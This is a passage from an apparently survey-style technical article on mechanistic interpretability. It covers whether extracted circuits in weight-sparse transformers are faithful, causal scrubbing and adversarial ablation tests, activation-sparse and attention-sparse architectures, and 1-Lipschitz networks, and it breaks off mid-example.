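A circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task without describing how the full model does that task. Circuit extraction ablates everything outside the circuit, and the network that remains may solve the task differently. Drori cites earlier research in which learned masks made networks with random, untrained weights perform well on image tasks. Finding a circuit that works is therefore weak evidence that the full model uses it.

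In a February 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' work, Drori looked for this problem in weight-sparse language models and found it.

### Repeating the experiment on stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of simple English stories. One was dense, with 128 channels. The three sparse models had between 1,024 and 4,096 channels, and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights were nonzero. There were three tasks:

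- choosing "he" or "she", as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- choosing "him" or "her" to refer to the first person named, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than the dense one, and these circuits looked readable. In the "him" or "her" circuit, for example, one node is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it suppresses "him". The attention head that feeds this node attends mostly to the start of the sentence, where the first name is.

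Gao and colleagues' original method replaced ablated nodes with their averages. Drori replaced them with zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. Matching a pronoun to a name took around 10 nodes with zero ablation and around 100 with mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. A reader who replied to the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, so it isn't clear how much the effect on circuit size depends on the setup.

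### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the required answers made no sense. After a sentence about a woman, the circuit had to produce "when", and after a sentence about a man, it had to produce "is", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Nothing in the training stories would teach a model to do this. Yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to a probability of about 95% for the required word.

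The search chooses which nodes to keep and cannot change any weights, but this still leaves it a lot of freedom. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them. For almost any simple behaviour, some of these choices will produce it, and gradient descent is good at finding them.

The nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring because circuit size then seems to give some information about what the model has learned. But the nonsense task's 30-node circuit is still small, and someone who saw only its size and loss would probably accept it.

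This result also weakens an argument by Gao and colleagues for mean ablation, that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That may well be true of ablations chosen at random, but a search that minimises the task loss selects for the rare cases in which ablation helps.

### Missing attention and nodes that change their meaning

Even when the task is real, the circuit may perform it differently from the full model. On the prompt "when rita …, she", one attention head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The extracted circuit uses the same head but contains none of its query or key nodes, so the head's attention scores are all equal and it attends evenly to every token.

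The circuit still works because the only value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. Suppose the value is 1 for a female name, −1 for a male name and 0 for other tokens, and the name is one of seven tokens. If the full model puts 90% of its attention on the name, the head's output is 0.9 or −0.9. If attention is spread evenly over the seven tokens, the output is about 0.14 or −0.14. The sign is the same, so the circuit can still choose the right pronoun.

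Drori points out that the full model could not have used this shortcut. Its other value nodes presumably respond to other words, and uniform attention would mix all of them into the output. The circuit therefore leaves out the step in which the model finds the name. Mean ablation may not prevent this, since freezing every key at its average also makes the keys the same at every token.

Single nodes can change too. One node is positive on male names in the full model and close to zero on female ones. In the circuit, the same node is close to zero on male names and negative on female ones. This can happen without any change to the weights. For instance, the node might receive +1 for any name from one input and −1 for female names from another:

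| | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Without the "any name" input | 0 | −1 |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern. The change here is fairly mild because the node still separates the sexes. Other cases are worse. A node in the question-mark circuit is negative on questions and near zero on other sentences, and the circuit uses it to suppress the question mark. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question, so the label "question detector" would be accurate only within the circuit.

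### A rule that fits the prompts but not the model

The most serious failure concerns the choice between "him" and "her". In all the prompts used for extraction, the two people were of opposite sex. Two different rules then give the same answers, and only a prompt with two people of the same sex tells them apart:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
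| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, peter urged … | him | her |

In Drori's test, the model with 3,072 channels answered correctly 89% of the time when the two people's sexes differed and 81% when they were the same. If it relied only on the second person's name, it would score close to zero on the same-sex prompts, so it must mostly match the first person's name.

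Drori ran the extraction 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-sex prompts. They used the rule about the second name, which the full model does not rely on.

The full model may still contain something like that rule. It scores eight points lower on same-sex prompts, as we would expect if the second name had a small influence. The search could then have kept a minor part of the model and discarded the main one, since the penalty on nodes favours keeping only one of two routes to the same answer. Either way, the circuit poorly predicts what the model will do on new prompts. Runs with the same settings also gave circuits with completely different behaviour, which is worrying.

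Including same-sex prompts in the extraction would probably have excluded the wrong rule here. But researchers can only choose such prompts if they have already thought of the alternative rule, which is harder when nobody understands the behaviour yet. A better safeguard is to use the circuit to predict how the full model will behave on a new kind of input. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict correctly that the full model would fail on long lists, which is stronger evidence for the circuit than its size or loss.

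### Freezing the normalisation

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which amplifies the nodes that survive ablation. Drori confirmed that the residual stream entering the last normalisation was smaller in the circuits than in the full model, so normalisation scaled it up more.

To prevent this, Drori recorded the divisors that the full model used on each batch of text and made the circuit use the same ones. The circuits became much larger at any given loss, so their original sizes had depended on the amplification.

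Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful, though. On same-sex prompts, the new circuits did better in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and could not rule out luck, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared one set of tuned search settings. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle. Zhang later used a modified version, the clamp described earlier, for vision transformers.

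### What this means for sparse training

Drori concludes that the fault lies with the extraction method rather than sparse training. This seems right, since a model can have a simple mechanism even if the search finds a different one. But the main evidence for sparse training, the 16-fold difference in circuit size, came from this kind of search. Drori therefore proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

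Under a stricter test, sparse circuits might grow more than dense ones, which would shrink their advantage, or they might grow less. In Zhang's vision transformers, the pruned models' circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense model's until the clamp limited the amplification. Those models were pruned after dense training, though, so the same may not hold for models trained with sparse weights.

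Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits are necessary for the tasks, which rules out circuits made of nodes that the model doesn't need. But those nodes may still play different roles in the circuit and in the model. The attention head in the pronoun example could well be necessary to both, even though it finds the name in one and ignores position in the other.

A good measure of faithfulness may be hard to define. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated alone, then counted how many of the top 20 were in each circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. However, the missing nodes tended to be active on most inputs with no recognisable pattern, and Drori suspects that they only keep later activations in their usual range. An explanation of how the model chooses a pronoun arguably doesn't need to include them.

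### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues call mean ablation an imperfect test and say that full confidence in a circuit will require some form of causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced this method in 2022. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures whether the model still performs as well.

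Suppose that a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Someone proposes that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, and unit C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the explanation implies two kinds of replacement:

- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

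If A responds to the number's size and the network depends on that, the first replacement will change the output and expose the error. Ordinary ablation would miss the error because A is inside the circuit, which ablation leaves alone.

Causal scrubbing replaces a unit's activation with one from a random real input, which removes the unit's information about the current input but keeps its value in the normal range. Redwood Research argues for this approach because calling a unit irrelevant usually means that it carries no useful information about the current input, not that the model would work equally well without it. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't detect every wrong explanation.

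By this standard, the circuits of Gao and colleagues are not fully faithful. Values that supposedly have the same meaning can be swapped on some tasks but not on others. In early experiments, it was also much harder for a circuit to keep working when irrelevant nodes were replaced with random real activations than when they were mean-ablated.

Swapping activations is not always the stricter test, however. Gao and colleagues considered swapping them only between two versions of the same prompt. In one of their tasks, both versions use the same variable name, so every node that handles the name has the same activation in both. Swapping their activations changes nothing, so the test would wrongly classify these nodes as irrelevant, while mean ablation would reveal that they matter.

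### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

Another way to make the test stricter is to ablate only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or to do the most damage. If those nodes are irrelevant, it should not matter which of them remain.

This is harder to pass because parts of a model can cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the score of the word "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary test would call both irrelevant, but removing only the first lowers the score by 3. The online edition of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that both parts should count as important.

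Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a dense four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote its weight matrices as sums of simple parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other. They then looked for the parts needed to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown":

| Parts kept | What happens to the other parts | Probability of "her" |
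|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | 0.586 |
| 6 | All removed | 0.895 |
| 6 | An adversary removes some, wholly or partly | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six parts carry the princess's gender to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Together they also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown". This would be an excellent circuit by the usual standards, even though it leaves out everything in the model that favours other words. That omission is partly why it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

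Searching against an adversary gave a circuit of 150 parts instead of six. Random removal was not strict enough here. A search that used it kept 14 parts, and the adversary still reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. For "The prince lost his crown", even a circuit of 160 parts was incomplete, because the adversary could lower the probability of "his" from 0.512 in the full model to 0.383.

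In a second example, ordinary ablation gives a clearly wrong result. After the text `< u , v`, the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed certain attention parts in one layer of the full model, this fell to 0.015. When they removed the same parts from the extracted circuit, with everything outside it ablated, the probability stayed near 1, which made an essential step look unnecessary. When an adversary chose what else to remove, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

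According to a post announcing the work, these findings cast some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits. That seems fair, although an adversary can also be too strict. A reply to Drori's post warns that an adversary may break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, and recommends making it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs. Nobody seems to have tried an adversary on the weight-sparse circuits, so it is also unclear how strict a test they would pass.

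An explanation that passes is much harder to read. Even for one word in one sentence, Bushnaq and colleagues traced only the strongest paths through their 150 parts and did not try to understand the rest.

Methods that don't search for masks can have similar problems. Drori expected circuits built from transcoder features to be more faithful, because the usual way of trimming them does not directly minimise the task loss, but wanted someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to doubt this. In a toy model with a known mechanism, transcoders that can write to several later layers produced the right output but replaced a chain of intermediate steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

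### Explaining one weight at a time

In the July 2026 study of single weights described earlier, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do not search for a circuit. They remove only one weight at a time, so there is no combination of ablations for a search to exploit. Their explanation of a weight also has to hold wherever that weight matters, not just on prompts for one task.

Up to 100 rules for where a weight matters are scored as described earlier, and only the best one counts. A good rule has high recovery, meaning that restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes most of the damage from removing it. It also has low inverse, meaning that restoring the weight everywhere else undoes little of the damage.

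For example, one weight in Drori's sparse story model seems to act on the words "would" and "could". Restoring the weight on those words undoes 27% of the rise in loss caused by removing it, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 73%. The score is the smaller of 0.27 and 1 − 0.73, which is 0.27, below the 0.75 needed to pass. The rule may be true, but most of the weight's effect is elsewhere.

The test allows a rule to apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that applied to every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything. A random rule that applies to half of all tokens scores about 0.5, so a weight is unlikely to pass just because its rule is broad.

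The percentage of weights that pass depends heavily on how the rules are checked:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Most of the apparent successes in the dense models disappear under the strictest check, which produced the rates reported earlier. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights, compared with about 85 to 90% in the sparse models. The rest depended on the text used.

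This explains why the study's abstracts give different figures. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the results on one new sample, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The abstract of the longer version gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the three checks. The strict figures of 15.0% and 9.6% are the safest to use, though they may exclude some weights with good explanations but noisy scores.

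Some failures occur because the rules are too limited. One weight in the circuit for closing quotations makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and they profiled the 20 inputs with the strongest effects. Six of these inputs also respond to verbs of speech, while others lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thought or respond to commas and full stops. The effects of the other 66 were too small to distinguish from noise.

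Most of the working weights in sparse models have no tested explanation, so a few readable circuits cannot rule out other behaviour in the same model. Even someone who understands how nine connections close a quotation may not know what else those connections do. The weakest weights may matter little individually, but removing them one at a time cannot show whether they matter together. These gaps limit what can be concluded from the circuits, but they do not show that sparse models are mostly incomprehensible.

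## Sparse activations and sparse attention

Researchers can limit how much of a network is active on any one input, rather than limiting its connections. An explanation of a single prediction can then ignore the inactive parts, but another input may activate different parts and need a different explanation. Researchers have applied these limits to the neurons in MLP layers and to the links between tokens in attention layers.

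### Softmax linear units

An early version came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in each MLP layer with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x lists the sums that the layer's neurons receive. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest sums get most of the total. Multiplying each sum by its share makes the neurons compete:

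| Sums | After SoLU (approximately) |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks. This should make the network more likely to learn a separate neuron for each feature.

With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after SoLU restored their performance. Models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, then performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

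To test interpretability, members of the team spent one or two minutes per neuron reading the texts that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60. A model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between, so SoLU accounts for only part of the gain.

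The normalisation also undoes part of SoLU's intended effect, because it gives every list the same mean and overall size. In the table, SoLU leaves the first pattern about six times as strong as the third. After normalisation they are equally strong, and the third is (1, −1, 1, −1) again. The next layer therefore receives the spread-out feature at full strength, even though it is barely visible in the neurons before normalisation.

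There is some evidence that this happens in the real models. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand texts that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". Unrelated texts were much more common after normalisation than before, especially among weak activations. The check was informal and unblinded, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too large to be due to bias.

They later added a warning about their main test. A neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to many others when weakly active, and an architecture that favours strong, clean activations makes this more likely. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence about the neurons' strongest responses but weak evidence that they became monosemantic. Barez and colleagues conclude that a local constraint may just move superposition elsewhere, and see this as a reason to constrain the whole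 network, as weight-sparse training does.

### Keeping only the most active neurons

A simpler fix is to set the losing neurons to exactly zero, which leaves normalisation nothing to restore. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with MLP layers that compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

V_in contains the neurons' input weights and V_out their output weights. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. If K is 2 and four neurons receive sums of 3, 1, −2 and 2.5, ReLU gives (3, 1, 0, 2.5) and TopK gives (3, 0, 0, 2.5). The layer's output is then 3 times the first neuron's output vector plus 2.5 times the fourth's.

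The researchers trained 35 small models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, with one model for each combination of seven widths and five K settings (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Their main model has five layers, 8,192 neurons per MLP layer and a K of 8, so about 0.1% of its neurons are active on each token. By comparison, the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues keep a quarter of activations.

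To score the neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each one from the texts that activated it most. It then used only this description to decide which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 0.5. The averages over 100 neurons per model were:

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | none | 0.565 |
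| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The comparison at equal width is the most informative because it shows that having more neurons accounts for only a small part of the gain. In the comparison at equal loss, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons, although loss across the 35 models depended more on width than on K.

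All the models used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. The test also favours strong activations, because it picks active texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. One neuron in the sparse model responds most to the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "she saw something strange – a broken wheel". It is also active, at about a tenth of its maximum, on "It" in a sentence about how foolish it was to throw a telephone away. TopK removes most weak activations but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones fit the description.

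### Circuits of about 12 neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They added neurons to a circuit, guided by each neuron's effect on this probability, until the circuit kept 95% of it with all other neurons set to zero. This took 11 neurons. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", some respond to a hungry character or a name, and those in later layers promote verbs, including "eat". For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

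These circuits reproduce predictions better than they account for everything that contributes to them. Removing the 11 neurons reduced the probability of "eat" to a fifth of its original value. But for "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", and removing them left the word with 90% of its original probability, so the model must have other ways to predict it.

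The circuits are also small partly because the model limits how many neurons can be active. With five layers and eight active neurons per layer for each token, a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 neurons. A circuit for one prompt has less to compute than a circuit for a whole task, and the count leaves out attention, which keeps working normally. There are no matching circuits for the dense models, so the median of 12 does not show how much sparsity helped. The search also selects neurons for their effect on one target word, and Drori's experiments with weight-sparse models showed that such a search can find circuits that the full model doesn't use.

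### Using the neurons as a reference

Researchers usually can't check whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds are ones the network uses. A partial check is possible in the sparse model, because each MLP output is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reconstruct one layer's output, and a transcoder to predict the same output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, so an exact solution existed for each.

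Each neuron was matched to the learned feature whose output vector was most similar. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also outperformed the autoencoder when it had the wrong number of active features or used a different rule for choosing them. But a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder was far from recovering the neurons exactly.

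Korznikov and colleagues call the neurons an operational ground truth. The layer adds up the neurons' output vectors by construction, but treating the neurons as the right units for an explanation is a further assumption. Suppose two neurons have perpendicular output vectors of equal length and are always active together at equal strength. A method that merges them into one feature describes the output perfectly, and probably more simply, but the test would count this as a partial failure because the feature's vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with each neuron's vector. The interpretability score of 0.866 makes the assumption reasonable for most neurons, though not all.

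The sparse model also allows a more realistic test of the theory of superposition. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192, and measured which dense neurons were active alongside each sparse one. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a dense one. The second number is close to the 160 expected from eightfold compression (20 × 8).

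One dense neuron, for example, combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which were active on "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and carried information about body parts, verbs, the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

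The figure of 150 may be somewhat inflated. Eight sparse neurons are usually active at once, so some of the 150 may be counted only because they tend to be active alongside others. But the experiment shows that compressing a layer of fairly clean neurons into a narrower one produces polysemantic neurons, on natural language and without features designed by the researchers. It is less clear that ordinary training works the same way, because an ordinary model has no sparse layer to imitate.

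### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Constraining activations would matter less if ordinary models already used only a few neurons for each task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this is true in at least some cases. They studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is", by measuring the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms. When they mean-ablated all but about 200 of the model's several hundred thousand MLP neurons, nearly all of this gap remained. Ablating those 200 instead removed most of it.

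These circuits were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, partly because researchers had looked at the output of each MLP layer, after the output weights had mixed the neurons. Using the neurons themselves instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap. It treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for the given input, which makes the gradients more reliable.

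Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron usually changed the answer from the capital to the state.

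Arora and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve 80% of the effect. Llama's circuits are therefore sparse in nodes but not in edges, whereas circuits in weight-sparse models have few of both. Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, since the same neuron could be important for many unrelated tasks.

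Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about 13 ordinary language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. On 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, they kept the connections that carried the largest updates, set the others to zero and compared the full next-token distribution with the original model's. The error fell roughly linearly as they kept more connections, so no small set of connections accounted for nearly all of the computation. In one seven-billion-parameter model, about 30% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token, but recovering the whole distribution took far more.

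Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. In this invented example, a circuit is perfect by one measure and poor by the other:

| Next word | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| are | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| were | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| have | 0.15 | 0.00 |

"Are" is ten times as likely as "is" in both columns, so the gap between their scores is the same, and by that measure the circuit is fully faithful. Kervadec and colleagues instead take half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, which is ½(0.40 + 0.04 + 0.29 + 0.15) = 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few neurons can determine which of two verb forms is more likely, while a much larger part of the network determines which other words are plausible.

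The two groups also counted different things. Kervadec and colleagues treat each MLP layer as a single connection per token, so they can't detect whether only a few neurons inside it matter. They acknowledge that their estimates may be too high, because setting connections to zero can push later activations outside their normal range and because the largest updates are not always the most useful.

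The share of the network needed for a prediction also depends on the text. Rare words needed more connections than common ones, and the passages that needed more connections in one model tended to need more in the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. A circuit from one simple task is therefore a poor guide to how sparse a model's computation is in general. The 12-neuron circuits in the sparse story model have the same limitation, and they preserve the probability of only one word.

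### An early doubt about sparse attention

In ordinary attention, every token in view receives some weight, because softmax never gives exactly zero. Some other functions can. One of them, sparsemax, chooses the non-negative weights summing to one that lie closest to the scores. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The zero weight alone does not show that the third token had no influence on the answer.

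Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that sparse attention doesn't necessarily make a model more interpretable. Attention usually operates on internal representations, which already mix information from several words. In "not good", the representation at "good" may already include information from "not", so a model could attend only to "good" and still depend on both words.

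One study measured how many input words influenced each internal representation in small classifiers of film reviews and newsgroup posts. Its score was 0 if only one word mattered and 1 if all mattered equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparse attention did not bring them close to 0. On film reviews, making attention sparser also weakened the match between attention weights and gradient-based measures of which words mattered.

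Meister and colleagues suspect that the constraint caused the models to spread information across more representations. They note that gradients are an imperfect guide to importance, so the weaker match does not prove that attention became misleading. The basic objection does not depend on that result, because attention to only a few positions does not narrow down the causes if each position contains information from the whole text.

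### Cutting attention links in trained models

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, limited attention in every layer of an existing language model and continued its training. They added a random gate to each link between two tokens. The gate is open with probability σ(q·k), where q is the receiving token's query, k is the sending token's key, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The link then carries

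gate × ordinary attention weight × value,

so a closed gate blocks it completely.

For example, suppose q·k is 3 for one token and −5 for the only other token in view. Their gates are open with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.007, so the expected number of links is about 0.96. Ordinary attention divides these scores by the square root of the key dimension before applying softmax. With 64-dimensional keys, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, so the second token's gate almost always blocks a token that ordinary attention would give substantial weight.

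Training minimises the expected number of links while keeping the prediction loss below a fixed limit τ. In practice, it minimises

number of links + λ · (loss − τ)

and adjusts λ along the way. While the loss is below the limit, λ falls and the pressure to remove links grows. If the loss exceeds the limit, λ rises and training puts more weight on prediction again. The researchers therefore choose how much accuracy to give up, and the procedure finds out how many links can go.

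| Model | Original loss | Limit on loss | Links left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. In GPT-2, 0.22% of possible links is far less than one link per token in an average head, so most heads pass nothing to most tokens. Across all 144 heads, that is roughly 10 to 20 links per token for the 64-token texts used in training.

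The gates also changed how GPT-2 uses the first token. In the original model, heads in most layers put much of their attention on that token, but in the sparse model this stops almost entirely after the first few layers. A likely reason is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to pass on still has to attend to something. With gates, it can close its links instead.

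### Smaller attention circuits

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads and links by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of that preference. To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. The tasks for the two models also included working out who receives an object in a sentence, choosing a year later than a given one, and completing a function's documentation. The sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

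The number of links fell by a smaller factor in the circuits than in the whole model, where GPT-2 kept about 1 link in 450 and OLMo about 1 in 230. A task therefore uses a larger share of the links that remain. Zhang's pruned vision transformers showed a similar pattern when measured by weights, but in GPT-2 and OLMo the number of heads fell too, and the remaining links are often few enough to inspect.

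The sparse model's attention links are also easier to connect to features. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced which attention components carry one feature's influence on another. In the sparse model, one-sixteenth as many pairs of tokens and heads were needed to explain 90% of a typical influence. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Computing all the influences for a prompt took minutes instead of hours, because closed links need no calculation.

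Within each head, only 5 to 10% of the sparse model's links matched the strongest links of the original model, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. The two models' most important heads for a task overlapped by 40 to 50%. If much of ordinary attention were redundant noise, as Barez and colleagues suggest it may be, most of the surviving links should have been among the original's strongest. The long additional training must have reorganised attention considerably, as Draye and colleagues say they intended, so the sparse model's circuits are only a rough guide to the original's.

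### What the links leave out

Limiting attention links in every layer answers part of the objection from Meister and colleagues, whose sparse attention operated on representations that earlier layers had already mixed without such a limit. In the models of Draye and colleagues, the mixing also goes through few links, so one can trace it back layer by layer. In a small transformer trained with the same penalty to add two-digit numbers, the links seem to give a complete picture of the computation. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits it must add, and in the second it attends to the carry only when there is one.

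In a language model, the links show where information went but not what it was, because the value passed along a link has many dimensions and can contain many features at once. The links also don't show why their gates opened. To explain this for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues had to examine the transcoder features behind the queries and keys, and they found that features for "opposite" and "large" both helped to open the links. That explanation relies on a transcoder that only approximates the model's MLP layers, so any errors in the transcoder carry over into it.

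The MLP layers stay dense, and much of the computation between attention layers happens in them. Draye and colleagues propose combining sparse attention with sparse weights or with many small expert networks, but they have not yet tested whether the benefits are cumulative.

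## Limiting how fast outputs and explanations can change

Most work on stability constraints limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. Saliency maps are gradients of the output, and this limit often makes them clearer. The maps can still change abruptly, so some researchers constrain the explanation itself.

### Building a 1-Lipschitz network

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so the network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by this factor, which brings the constant to 1.

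Dividing a matrix by its largest stretch factor can make signals in other directions too weak. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5. Dividing the matrix by 2 reduces these factors to 1 and 0.25. Ten such layers in a row would shrink a signal in the second direction by a factor of about a million, so the network could hardly use it.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore also make each matrix nearly orthogonal, which means all its stretching factors are close to 1. They use an algorithm that repeatedly replaces each factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.25 becomes 0.37, then 0.53, 0.72, 0.89 and 0.98, while a factor of 1 stays the same.

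ReLU is 1-Lipschitz too, but it loses part of the signal by setting negative values to zero. The 1-Lipschitz networks instead use GroupSort2, which sorts each pair of activations in ascending order and so keeps both values. For example, GroupSort2 turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), while ReLU turns it into (3, 0). With layers like these, the product of the layers' constants should be close to the network's true constant. In the two-input network from the first section, the product was almost 50% larger than the true constant.

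The construction does not carry over directly to transformers. Standard attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit as the inputs grow. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that standard attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs, although Lipschitz variants exist. Serrurier and colleagues tested only image classifiers without attention.

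### Why ordinary saliency maps are noisy

A function can have steep slopes without its output going far. For example,

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

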